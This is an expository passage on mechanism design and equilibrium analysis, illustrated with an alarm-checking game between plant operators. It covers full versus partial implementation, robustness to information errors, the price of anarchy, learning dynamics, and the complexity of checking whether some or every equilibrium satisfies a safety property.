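A mechanism partially implements f if, in every state θ, some equilibrium produces f(θ). It fully implements f if, in every state θ, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium produces f(θ). Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, split full implementation into the same two parts, requiring that a good equilibrium always exists and that no bad one does. Partial implementation corresponds to the existential check, and full implementation corresponds to the universal check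 plus the requirement that an equilibrium exists.

Some recent designs aim only for partial implementation. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a platform where language models can reuse one creator's work to improve another's. The platform rewards each creator with a fixed share of the quality of their own content. The paper proves that such schemes always have a Pareto-dominant equilibrium, one that every creator likes at least as much as any other equilibrium, and looks for the shares that maximise total quality in it.

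Worse equilibria can remain. Suppose two creators choose efforts x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the quality of each one's content is x₁x₂. Each creator's payoff is half that quality, minus xᵢ/4 for their own effort. If one creator makes full effort, the other's payoff rises by 1/4 per unit of effort, so full effort is best. If one makes no effort, the other's payoff falls by 1/4 per unit of effort, so no effort is best. The platform hopes for the equilibrium in which both make full effort, but both making no effort is also an equilibrium, as in the alarm game.

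### What Maskin monotonicity rules out

The economist Eric Maskin proved that a mechanism can fully implement f in Nash equilibrium only if f is monotonic. Let a = f(θ′), and let θ″ be another state. Suppose that for every player i and every outcome b,

uᵢ(a; θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b; θ′) implies uᵢ(a; θ″) ≥ uᵢ(b; θ″).

In other words, no player ranks a lower in θ″ than in θ′. Monotonicity then requires that f(θ″) = a.

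The proof starts with a mechanism that fully implements f. In state θ′, some equilibrium produces a, and each player likes a at least as much as any outcome they could get by changing only their own choice. By assumption, this is still true in state θ″, so the same choices are an equilibrium there and again produce a. Every equilibrium in θ″ produces f(θ″), so f(θ″) must be a.

For example, suppose a plant's sensors have failed, and only Ana and Ben can tell whether there is a fault. The designer wants the controller to shut the plant down if there is a fault and keep it running otherwise. Both operators lose a day's pay in a shutdown and don't care about faults. They prefer to keep the plant running whether or not there is a fault, so any answers that form an equilibrium in one case also form one in the other. No voting rule or questionnaire can therefore fully implement what the designer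 wants. The operators first need a reason to prefer a shutdown when there is a fault.

A goal that is the same in every state is always monotonic. Maskin's condition therefore doesn't prevent a designer from making the operators catch the fault in every equilibrium of the alarm game. The condition matters when the safe action depends on something that only the people in the game know.

### Bad equilibria that small errors bring back

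A designer can try to avoid Maskin's condition by counting only subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude threats that nobody would carry out. In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that mechanisms with several stages can then fully implement almost any rule.

Aghion and colleagues explain the method with the sale of a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both parties know which, but they can't prove it in court. The buyer is supposed to pay the true value. This rule is not monotonic, because a buyer who accepts a price of 10 when the good is worth 10 likes that price even more when it is worth 14, and the seller's preferences don't change.

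The buyer announces the good's value and pays that amount, unless he announces 10 and the seller challenges him. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. If the seller challenges, he has to pay the fine whether or not he buys. Buying then gives him 14 − 6 = 8 and refusing gives him an expected 7, so he buys. The seller therefore challenges, because she gets 15 instead of 10, and the buyer ends up with −1 instead of the 0 he would have had by telling the truth. If the good really is worth 10, a challenged buyer gets 4 by buying and 5 by refusing, so he refuses, and the seller loses by challenging. Telling the truth is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

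The game also has a bad Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges because she expects him to refuse. Subgame perfection excludes it, because a buyer who knows that the good is worth 14 would not refuse.

Now suppose that the buyer and seller each see only a signal of the value that is very rarely wrong. Aghion and colleagues choose the error rates so that when the two signals differ, the low one is probably right. A buyer with a high signal can then announce 10 without being challenged. If the seller did challenge him, he could conclude that she had seen a low signal and that the good was probably worth only 10, so he would refuse it. The seller expects this and doesn't challenge. These strategies form a sequential equilibrium (the counterpart of a subgame-perfect equilibrium when players have private information) however small the error rates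 are.

The paper proves that if a finite mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, arbitrarily small errors in the players' information can create a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The good equilibrium can also disappear. If the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's, a seller who expects honesty will believe an announcement of 10 over her own signal and won't challenge it, so the buyer gains by lying.

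A universal check that covers only subgame-perfect equilibria may therefore succeed just because the model assumes that everyone knows the state exactly. Full implementation in Nash equilibrium is more robust. Aghion and colleagues point out that a good equilibrium survives small errors in information if it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by switching. If the mechanism is also finite and all its Nash equilibria are good, all equilibria stay close to the desired outcome under such errors.

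People may not follow the subgame-perfect equilibrium even when they have perfect information. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in a laboratory. The mechanism failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases, even when the buyer and seller both knew the good's value.

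### Continuous implementation

A designer might require only one good equilibrium, but want it to survive small errors in the model of the players. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, show that this requirement is closely connected to full implementation in rationalizable strategies, which is stricter than requiring every Nash equilibrium to be acceptable.

They describe each player by a type, which specifies the player's beliefs about the state, about the other players' beliefs, and so on without end. The designer's model contains finitely many types. A larger model adds others, and a sequence of types approaches an original type if its beliefs converge to the original ones at every level. A mechanism continuously implements f if every larger model has an equilibrium with two properties:

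- Players of the original types don't randomise.
- Whenever a sequence of types approaches the original types t, the outcome approaches f(t).

In the *Supplement to "Continuous Implementation"* (2012), they prove a result in each direction:

- Suppose a finite mechanism produces f(t) for every combination of rationalizable messages that the original types t could send. Then it continuously implements f.
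- Suppose a mechanism with countably many messages continuously implements f, and the larger models may include small costs of sending messages. Then, perhaps after the designer deletes some messages, every combination of rationalizable messages produces f(t).

The message costs break ties. The second result may require the designer to delete messages, so the original mechanism may have bad equilibria that use the deleted messages.

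The alarm game shows why a single good equilibrium may not survive. Suppose the designer can't rule out a state in which the operators are exhausted and trusting the controller is worth 5 to each of them instead of 3. An operator of type 0 believes that this is the state, and trusts the controller whatever the other does. Every later type is certain that the payoffs are the usual ones and that the other operator is one type lower. Type 1 therefore expects the other to trust the controller, and does the same. Type 2 expects this of type 1 and also trusts the controller, and the same reasoning applies to every later type.

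An operator of type 100 is certain of the usual payoffs, certain that the other operator is certain of them, and so on for a hundred levels. Her beliefs differ from those in the original model only at levels that no real person would think about, yet she trusts the controller. This small difference in beliefs is enough to take the operators from catching every fault, as they do in the original model's safe equilibrium, to catching none. The chain has to start from a possible state in which checking is not the best response to a colleague who checks. Without such a state, the safe equilibrium would survive.

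Oury and Tercieux build chains like this for each rationalizable message that remains after the deletions. They construct new types close to every original type, and these new types must send that message if the original types follow their equilibrium. The outcome near the original types has to stay close to f, so the message must already lead to f. The converse proof uses the fact that, in a finite mechanism, types close enough to an original type have no additional rationalizable messages, so every equilibrium gives the right outcome near the original types.

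Whether this should worry a designer depends on how many steps ahead people reason. In *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021) cite experiments in which people usually reason no more than three or four steps. They suppose that each player starts by assuming everyone else will be honest and reasons at most K steps from there. Almost any continuous rule is then continuously implementable, as long as each player strictly prefers the truth to any lie that could change the outcome. They attribute the strictness of Oury and Tercieux's requirement to equilibrium reasoning rather than to continuity alone.

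In the alarm game, suppose each operator starts by assuming that the other will check. With at most four steps of reasoning, an operator of type 100 never gets as far as considering the exhausted colleague, so she checks. But an operator who starts by assuming that the other will trust the controller will trust it too, however many steps she takes.

### Reward schemes for systems that run for ever

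Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for systems in which players act at the same time, over and over, and want the highest long-run average payoff. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) give the designer a budget β for rewards. A reward scheme κ adds a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 to player i's payoff whenever the system is in state s. The cost of the scheme is the sum of these numbers over all players and states, whether or not the system ever reaches those states. For a game G and a temporal-logic property φ, they define two problems:

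- Weak implementation: is there a scheme κ that costs at most β, such that some Nash equilibrium of the game with rewards, (G, κ), satisfies φ?
- Strong implementation: is there a scheme κ that costs at most β, such that (G, κ) has at least one Nash equilibrium and all its Nash equilibria satisfy φ?

If the test didn't require an equilibrium to exist, a designer could pass it by removing all the equilibria. In a single round of the alarm game, suppose Ana receives an extra 4 for checking alone and an extra 2 for trusting the controller while Ben checks. She then always wants to do the opposite of Ben, while he still wants to match her. No pure equilibrium is left, so "the operators catch the fault in every pure equilibrium" is trivially true. If the operators randomise, they catch the fault in only 3/8 of cases.

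In one of the paper's examples, two robots deliver parcels between opposite corners of a small grid. Each robot has two equally short routes, and both routes of one robot cross those of the other. Every combination of shortest routes is an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1/2 for each robot, but in some of these equilibria the robots keep meeting in the same square. If the designer adds 1 to a robot's payoff each time it arrives by its assigned route, a robot that keeps to that route averages 1 instead. The robots then settle into separate routes in every equilibrium. A small reward is enough because the robots were indifferent between their shortest routes.

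The procedure for strong implementation has four main steps:

1. Guess a scheme κ within the budget and add its rewards to the payoffs.
2. For each player i, choose a threshold zᵢ from the averages that player i could secure if all the others combined against them.
3. Delete every joint move from which some player i could deviate and then secure more than zᵢ.
4. Among the remaining moves, look for infinite runs in which every player i averages at least zᵢ.

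The runs found this way, over all choices of thresholds, are exactly those that some Nash equilibrium produces. Strong implementation requires that at least one such run exist and that all of them satisfy φ, while weak implementation requires only that one of them does.

If φ is a formula of linear temporal logic, both problems are PSPACE-complete, like ordinary model checking. They are therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The two problems differ for GR(1), a simpler class of properties with the form "if these things happen infinitely often, so do those". Weak implementation is then NP-complete, so a computer can check a solution quickly once it has been found. Strong implementation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. Checking a scheme in this case also requires showing that no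 equilibrium violates φ.

### The price of safety in the alarm game

The alarm game meets the existential standard without any rule change, because both operators checking is already an equilibrium. To meet the universal standard, the manager has to eliminate the equilibrium in which both trust the controller and the one in which they randomise.

Suppose the manager pays Ana a bonus b whenever she checks. If she checks, she gets 4 + b if Ben checks too and b if he doesn't. If she trusts the controller, she gets 3. When b is above 3, checking is better for her whatever Ben does. Ben can work this out, so he checks too, since that gets him 4 instead of 3. The only equilibrium is now for both to check, even if the operators can randomise.

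Dividing the same money equally doesn't work. If each operator gets a bonus of 1.6, an operator who checks alone gets only 1.6, so both trusting the controller is still an equilibrium. The bonuses make checking less risky, since an operator now needs to be 35 percent sure that the other will check, instead of 75 percent. But to eliminate the bad equilibrium with equal bonuses, the manager has to pay each operator more than 3.

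A guarantee costs the manager less than a bonus. Suppose the manager promises to pay Ana more than 3 if she checks and Ben doesn't. Checking is again better for her whatever Ben does, so Ben checks too, and the manager never has to pay.

| Scheme | Manager pays per fault if both check | Is the unsafe equilibrium gone? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | No |
| Bonus of 1.6 for each operator | 3.2 | No |
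| Bonus above 3 for Ana | Just over 3 | Yes |
| Bonus above 3 for each operator | Just over 6 | Yes |
| Guarantee above 3 for Ana | 0 | Yes |

One advantage of paying both operators bonuses above 3 is that each checks regardless of what they believe about the other. When only Ana has a bonus or guarantee, Ben checks because he knows about it and expects her to respond to it. If the manager keeps Ana's payment secret, Ben has no new reason to check.

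A guarantee barely above 3 also leaves little room for error. If it is 3.1, Ana gains only 0.1 by checking when Ben trusts the controller, so both trusting it is still an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.1. With a guarantee of 4, in every unsafe combination of actions, at least one operator could gain at least 1 by switching. Raising the guarantee further doesn't increase this minimum gain, because if Ana checks and Ben trusts the controller, Ben gains exactly 1 by checking too.

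The guarantee of 4 also stops the chain of doubts that started with an exhausted operator. Ana now checks whenever she is certain of the usual payoffs, whatever she believes about Ben. If Ben is also certain of them, he trusts the controller only if he thinks Ana is exhausted. Every operator of type 2 or higher checks, so the safe outcome still holds when the model has small errors, as Oury and Tercieux's first result implies.

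These calculations treat each alarm as a separate game. If the same operators respond to alarm after alarm and care about their average payoff, as in the games of Gutierrez and colleagues, a guarantee for Ana alone is not enough. Suppose she checks every time, Ben never does, and she threatens to stop for good if he ever starts. Ana averages 4, the most she can get. Ben averages 3 and can't raise his average by checking, because Ana would then stop. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the operators catch no faults and the manager pays Ana 4 for each one.

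The manager can solve the problem by guaranteeing both operators 4 for checking. Each gets only 3 for trusting the controller, whatever the other does, so threats have no effect. In every equilibrium both average 4, so they miss at most a vanishing fraction of faults. If both always check, the manager still pays nothing.

### When the manager sees only the result

All these schemes require the manager to know who checked. Suppose she knows only whether the operators caught the fault, and offers them a bonus for each fault they catch. An operator who checks alone doesn't catch the fault and gets no bonus. So it is still an equilibrium for both operators to trust the controller, however large the bonus is.

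Rewards for success can make everyone's effort the only equilibrium if one person's effort improves the odds even when the other makes none. Winter (2004), in *Incentives and discrimination*, found that the cheapest way to do this can be to pay identical workers different amounts. For example, suppose two workers each have one task, and the project succeeds only if both tasks do. A worker who makes an effort always succeeds, and a worker who makes no effort succeeds half the time. Effort costs 1, and each worker receives a reward v if the project succeeds.

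If the other worker makes an effort, a worker gets v − 1 with effort and v/2 without it, so effort is better when v is above 2. If the other makes no effort, the payoffs are v/2 − 1 and v/4, so effort is better only when v is above 4. A manager who needs just one good equilibrium can therefore offer each worker slightly more than 2, a total of just over 4. To make effort by both the only equilibrium, she can offer one worker slightly more than 4 and the other slightly more than 2. The first worker then makes an effort whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, does better by making one too. The total is just over 6, compared with just over 8 if both workers must get the same offer.

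*Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay* describes an experiment, based on Winter's game, that tested whether workers resent unequal pay and make less effort. It found no such effect, and unequal pay helped participants coordinate as they gained experience. However, those who received a low payment from another participant acting as manager made significantly less effort, whether or not their partner received more.

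## Whether the worst equilibrium overstates the danger

A plant manager may object to paying to remove an equilibrium that Ana and Ben would never have reached. Whether the universal check is too pessimistic depends on how bad the worst equilibria are and how likely people are to play them. Researchers have studied both questions most thoroughly in congestion games, where players choose among shared resources, such as roads or network links, and the cost of using each one depends on how many players use it.

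### The gap between the best and worst equilibrium

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any combination of choices could achieve. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues consider the price of stability the natural measure when a network protocol suggests a path to each user, because the protocol can suggest the best equilibrium. They consider the price of anarchy better suited to situations with no such protocol.

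In their game, k users each need a connection, and the users of a link split its cost equally. Suppose all the users have the same start and destination and can choose between two links, one costing 1 and the other k. If everyone takes the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would pay the whole cost of the cheap link, which is also 1, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium costs k times the optimum.

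With k users, the best equilibrium costs at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the optimum. To prove this, Anshelevich and colleagues define a potential, which is the sum of c × H(x) over all links, where c is a link's cost and x is the number of its users. When one user changes path, the potential changes by exactly as much as that user's cost. If users start from the cheapest possible network and switch one at a time whenever they can save money, each switch lowers the potential, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. The potential is never less than the cost of the network, and it started at no more than H(k) times the optimum, so this equilibrium costs at most H(k) times the optimum. With 100 users, the worst equilibrium can cost 100 times the optimum, but the best costs at most 5.2 times the optimum.

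Designing for the worst equilibrium can also make the best one worse, which is a loss if people would have reached the best one. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, studied taxes on resources where each extra user adds at least as much cost as the one before. They proved that the taxes that minimise the price of anarchy make the price of stability equal to it. When costs rise linearly, these taxes reduce the price of anarchy from 2.5 to about 2.01, but the cost of the best equilibrium can then reach about 2.01 times the optimum, compared with at most about 1.58 times without taxes.

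### Indifference at the worst equilibrium

George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias constructed a game with three drivers that reaches the ratio of 2.5. Each driver has their own first road and second road, and the time in minutes to travel any road equals the number of drivers on it. A driver's short route is made up of their own two roads, and their long route of the next driver's first road and both other drivers' second roads.

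If everyone takes the short route, each driver needs 2 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, each needs 5 minutes, because each first road has one driver and each second road has two. A driver who switches alone to the short route still needs 5 minutes, since the others are using those roads. So everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium. But the short route saves a driver 2 minutes for each other driver who takes their own short route, so anyone who sees any chance of that should take it.

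Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, that if a game attains the price of anarchy of its class exactly, every player is indifferent between their action in the worst equilibrium and their action in the optimum. The theorem covers pure equilibria of congestion games with finitely many players, costs that rise in the way Chandan and colleagues require, and tolls that depend only on the resource they apply to.

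For games without tolls, the reason is easy to see from an inequality that Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls smoothness. Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Let s be an equilibrium and s* the optimum. The left side adds up what each player would pay after switching alone to their optimal action. Hill and colleagues define the stability margin S as the total increase in cost from those switches, divided by C(s). The left side is then (1 + S)C(s), and rearranging gives

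C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S).

Congestion games with costs ax + b, where a and b are non-negative, are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is therefore 2.5 when S is 0 and falls as S grows. An equilibrium that costs 2.5 times the optimum must have S = 0. No player can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so every player must then break even. An equilibrium that costs twice the optimum can have an S of at most 1/6. Hill and colleagues replace this bound with a linear programme that also handles tolls and is tighter in some cases. They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, and that players might avoid them by randomising among equally good actions.

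*The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) includes a similar result for games in which each player selects one resource to cover. Arbitrarily small changes to a worst-case game can make its equilibria optimal.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether players who learn from experience would ever reach such equilibria in the standard games that establish the ratio of 2.5, including the one with three drivers. Under smooth learning rules that steadily lower the potential, the worst equilibrium in these games is unstable, and a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of leading to it. In the three-driver game, this equilibrium has the highest potential of any outcome, so learning moves the drivers away from it. Piliouras and colleagues argue that a guarantee based on such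 equilibria is too pessimistic for players who learn.

### Noise as a way out

If players stay in a bad equilibrium only because they are indifferent, small random deviations should move them out of it. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, prove a version of this for two agents with a shared objective that has diminishing returns, such as the value of the places their sensors cover. Each agent's payoff is the amount it adds to the objective. Every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value.

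At each step, one randomly chosen agent picks an action whose payoff is within β of its best response, and each such action has a positive probability of being picked. Play eventually settles into a set of outcomes that the agents never leave and keep revisiting. Singh and Brown prove that this set always contains an outcome worth more than 1/2 + β, so the agents return infinitely often to an outcome better than the worst equilibrium. They also prove that no outcome in the set is worth less than 1/2 − 3β/2.

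In one of their examples, the equilibria are worth 1 and 0.51. With β = 0.1, the agents eventually leave the worse equilibrium, reach the optimum and stay there. With β = 0.2, they keep moving among all nine outcomes forever, including the worse equilibrium.

In another example, the equilibria are worth 1 and 0.71. With β = 0.2, agents who start at the optimum keep returning to an outcome worth 0.4, though less often if they usually choose best responses. A specification that the value never falls below 0.5 holds in both equilibria, but these agents violate it repeatedly. The theorem therefore supports a property of the form "something good happens infinitely often" (GF good), but not G ¬crash, which a single visit to a bad outcome violates.

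Singh and Brown's agents also move one at a time. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, shows that this assumption can matter a lot. In his load-balancing game, the owner of each job wants to use the least busy of m identical machines. In any Nash equilibrium, the busiest machine has less than twice the load of the busiest machine in the optimum. If owners move one at a time and very rarely make mistakes, the long-run ratio between these loads is at most 1.5. But if any group of owners can move at once, they may all choose the same empty machine. All the jobs can then keep ending up on one machine, and the ratio approaches m, however rare mistakes are. With ten machines, the long-run result can therefore be more than five times as bad as the worst equilibrium.

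### Bad equilibria that people have reason to stay in

The indifference theorem applies to games that attain the worst ratio in their class, so it doesn't show that bad equilibria are fragile in general. Suppose 100 users share the cost of either a link that costs 1 or one that costs 10. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 0.1. The total is ten times the optimum, but a user who switched alone would pay 1, ten times as much as before. Nine users would have to switch at a loss before a tenth could gain by joining them. This game is outside the class that Hill and colleagues study, because each link becomes cheaper for its users as more people join.

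For links like these, Penna proves that users who make rare mistakes eventually settle on the cheapest link, even if several can move at once. But his result describes the long run, in the limit as mistakes become vanishingly rare. The rarer mistakes are, the longer it takes for enough users to switch at a loss, and a safety case has to cover the years in which people use the system.

Piliouras and colleagues also find stable bad equilibria in ordinary congestion games. The bound of 2.5 assumes that b is not negative in the cost ax + b. They point out that real costs can violate this. If the first job on a machine takes 1 second and each later one takes 2 because of setup time, the total is 2x − 1 seconds for x jobs. Without the restriction, they construct a game with these costs, where w can be any number above 1:

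| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | w + 1 each | w each |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1 each | w + 1 each |

The game has a good equilibrium in which each player pays 1 and a bad one in which each pays w. A player who deviates alone from the bad equilibrium pays 1 more, so neither player is indifferent between staying and deviating. The price of anarchy grows without limit as w increases. Learning doesn't always avoid the bad equilibrium either. If the players start from random points, their average cost in some of these games is at least 26 percent above the optimum.

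The ratio also depends on where the cost scale puts zero. With w = 2, the bad equilibrium costs twice the optimum. If we subtract 0.99 from every cost, it costs 101 times the optimum, although nobody's incentives have changed. A ratio of total costs is therefore a poor guide to whether an equilibrium is dangerous or likely.

The unsafe equilibrium of the alarm game is not fragile, because when both operators trust the controller, an operator who starts checking alone loses 3.

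People who are indifferent can enter a bad equilibrium as easily as they can leave it. An operator who chooses at random between a safe action and an unsafe one with equal payoffs will choose the unsafe one half the time. Removing the unsafe equilibrium from the check would hide this risk.

Play can also be worse than every equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider a very large number of drivers who choose between two identical routes. The delay on a route is xᵖ when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimizes average delay. But drivers who react too strongly to past delays all crowd onto the route that was empty the day before, and then back again. As their reactions become stronger, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the minimum, or 16 times for p = 4. A universal check on average delay would therefore understate the danger here.

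### Bounds that hold beyond equilibrium

Some worst-case bounds hold even if players never settle into a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden's proof uses the equilibrium condition only to show that each player does no worse than they would by switching to one fixed action, s*ᵢ. Players who adjust over time satisfy this on average if they have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well as they would have done by always playing any single action. The bound of 2.5 therefore applies to their average total cost too. The bound also weakens gradually for approximate equilibria, where no player could reduce their cost much by switching. If each player's cost is at most 10 percent higher than it would be after any switch, Roughgarden's formula gives a ratio of about 2.9.

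No-regret play corresponds to coarse correlated equilibria, a wider set than the correlated equilibria described earlier. Nadav and Roughgarden show in *The Limits of Smoothness* that smoothness bounds cover a still wider set. Even coarse correlated equilibria include some very implausible behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues construct congestion games in which no-regret players choose a strictly dominated action in every round. The drivers who swing between two routes are not in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each would have had shorter delays by staying on one route.

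The same kind of reasoning gives a bound for the passing game. A driver with no regret averages at least 0.6, because always stopping guarantees that much. A crash is worth 0 and no outcome is worth more than 1, so at most 40 percent of meetings can end in a crash, the same limit as for correlated equilibria. This bound holds even if Dora and Emil don't agree on an equilibrium, but they have to learn from many meetings, and a crash can still be certain at the first one.

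Roughgarden's bounds limit average total cost, which may be a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If the optimum costs 100 a day, a ratio of 2.5 permits an average of 250. A system that costs 100 on most days and has an accident costing 15,000 on one day in a hundred stays within that limit.

Smoothness also fails for some games in which miscoordination is disastrous. Roughgarden gives the example of players who build a network together and suffer an infinite cost if it is disconnected. Combining one player's part of a good plan with the other players' parts of a different plan can disconnect the network, so the smoothness inequality fails for all finite λ and μ. Dora and Emil crash for a similar reason.

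### Evidence for leaving an equilibrium out

The most convincing way to exclude an equilibrium is to show that it relies on a strategy people have good reason to avoid. In the three-driver game, the long route is never faster than the short one and is often slower, so it is not an admissible strategy. The engineer must then check that the argument still holds if the model has errors. If the long route is 0.1 minutes faster than the model assumes, a driver who is sure that the others will take their long routes has a reason to do the same.

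A proof that people will leave the equilibrium should cover the class of games that the system belongs to and make realistic assumptions about how people adjust, including whether several can move at the same time. It also needs to show how long they take to leave and that they stay safe on the way.

Field data can help if they come from comparable groups of people. If the engineer observes n independent crews and none settles into the unsafe equilibrium, the 95 percent upper limit on the proportion that would do so is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of less than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 crews. A thousand alarms answered by the same crew don't count as a thousand independent observations, because a crew that has settled into one equilibrium tends to stay there. The engineer can also use a simulator to start some crews in the unsafe equilibrium and see whether they leave it.

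If an equilibrium is fragile, it may be easier to remove it than to argue that nobody will reach it. For example, a toll equivalent to 0.1 minutes of travel time on the long route makes the short route better whatever the other drivers do, so everyone takes the short route and nobody pays the toll.

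## What the checks cost and what existing tools report

An engineer has to find an unsafe equilibrium before removing it or arguing that nobody will reach it. The alarm game is small enough to solve by hand, but in a system that runs forever, a strategy covers infinitely many possible histories, so no program can try the strategy profiles one by one. Algorithms exist for many kinds of game, but the amount of computation they need varies enormously, and some tools check something other than what a safety claim requires.

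### Proving a "yes" and proving a "no"

Searching for an equilibrium that violates φ settles whether φ holds in every equilibrium, so the same algorithm can answer both the "some" and "every" questions, although different kinds of evidence prove each answer.

A person can prove that a system has an equilibrium with a crash by producing one. In many kinds of game, a computer can quickly confirm that nobody gains by leaving that equilibrium and that the crash occurs. Problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind make up the class NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. So if deciding whether some equilibrium has a crash is NP-complete, deciding whether every equilibrium avoids one is coNP-complete.

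One unsafe equilibrium disproves the claim that a safety property holds in every equilibrium, but finding many safe ones doesn't prove it. Most computer scientists believe that coNP-complete problems have no short proofs for all their "yes" answers. This matters when a search stops early. A program that finds a safe equilibrium after one second can stop, because it has shown that the property holds in some equilibrium. But if it searches for an unsafe equilibrium for a week and finds none, it hasn't shown that the property holds in every equilibrium unless it has covered every possibility.

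The difference disappears for problems that are complete for PSPACE or 2EXPTIME. These classes limit the memory or time a computer may use to reach the right answer, whether that answer is yes or no, so it can reverse the answer at the end and stay within the same limit.

### Finding a run that nobody gains by leaving

The main algorithm searches for a run of the system instead of a strategy profile. The strategies in an equilibrium produce a run and deter each player from leaving it. The strongest deterrent is for all the other players to combine against a player who leaves, and the most that player can still secure is called their punishment value. A run therefore belongs to some equilibrium exactly when no player could leave it at any point and secure more than the run gives them.

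In one version, which Gutierrez and colleagues prove correct, each player has a goal that a run either meets or misses. To find an equilibrium with property φ, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. For each player j, find the states from which the other players together can stop j from reaching j's goal.
2. Choose a set W of players who will reach their goals.
3. For each player j outside W, delete every joint move in which j, by choosing their own action, could reach a state where the others can no longer stop j.
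4. Search the remaining moves for a run that satisfies φ and the goals of everyone in W.
5. If there is no such run, try another set W until none remain.

Players in W already achieve their goals, and the others can't achieve theirs by deviating. With numerical payoffs, thresholds replace the goals, as in the procedure for reward schemes.

In the alarm game, suppose each operator's goal is for the fault to be caught, and the algorithm looks for an equilibrium in which the fault is missed. Either operator can stop the other from reaching this goal by trusting the controller. Since neither operator reaches the goal if the fault is missed, W must be empty. Step 3 then deletes every joint move except the one in which both trust the controller, because in all the others at least one operator can make sure the fault is caught. Step 4 finds the remaining move, which is the unsafe equilibrium.

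The algorithm counts even threats that people would never carry out. This can cause false alarms in the universal check. More dangerously, it can let a system pass the existential check because of a safe run that depends on such a threat.

The algorithm also assumes that every player sees every action. Gutierrez and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists in games with more than two players and imperfect information.

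### How the cost depends on the game

The table shows how hard both checks are for different kinds of game. In the rows without chance, players use pure strategies in any game with more than one round.

| Game | Does some equilibrium have the property? | Does every equilibrium have it? |
|---|---|---|
| One round, payoffs listed in a table, pure strategies | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One round, two players, mixed strategies | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
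| Temporal-logic goals and property | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) goals, temporal-logic property | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Parity goals, players take turns | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Players minimise the cost of reaching a target, taking turns | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Mean-payoff, temporal-logic property | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean-payoff, GR(1) property | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
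| Energy | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Stochastic, each player succeeds only if their goal has probability one | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Stochastic, players maximise the probability of their goals | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| The same, with limited memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For a one-round game with pure strategies, a program can test every cell of the payoff table. Mixed strategies make the problem much harder. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with certain simple properties, such as giving each player at least a specified payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later proved many such results with a single construction.

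The number of steps needed to solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Gutierrez and colleagues reduce the complexity by restricting the players' goals to GR(1), the class of "infinitely often" properties mentioned earlier with reward schemes.

The universal check searches for an equilibrium that satisfies the negation of the property, and the negation of a GR(1) property usually isn't GR(1). For a safety property, the modeller can avoid this difficulty by adding a flag that switches on at the first crash and stays on, which at most doubles the number of states. A run is then safe exactly when the flag is off infinitely often, and unsafe exactly when it is on infinitely often. Both conditions are GR(1), so the universal check of a safety property in a mean-payoff game is in coNP.

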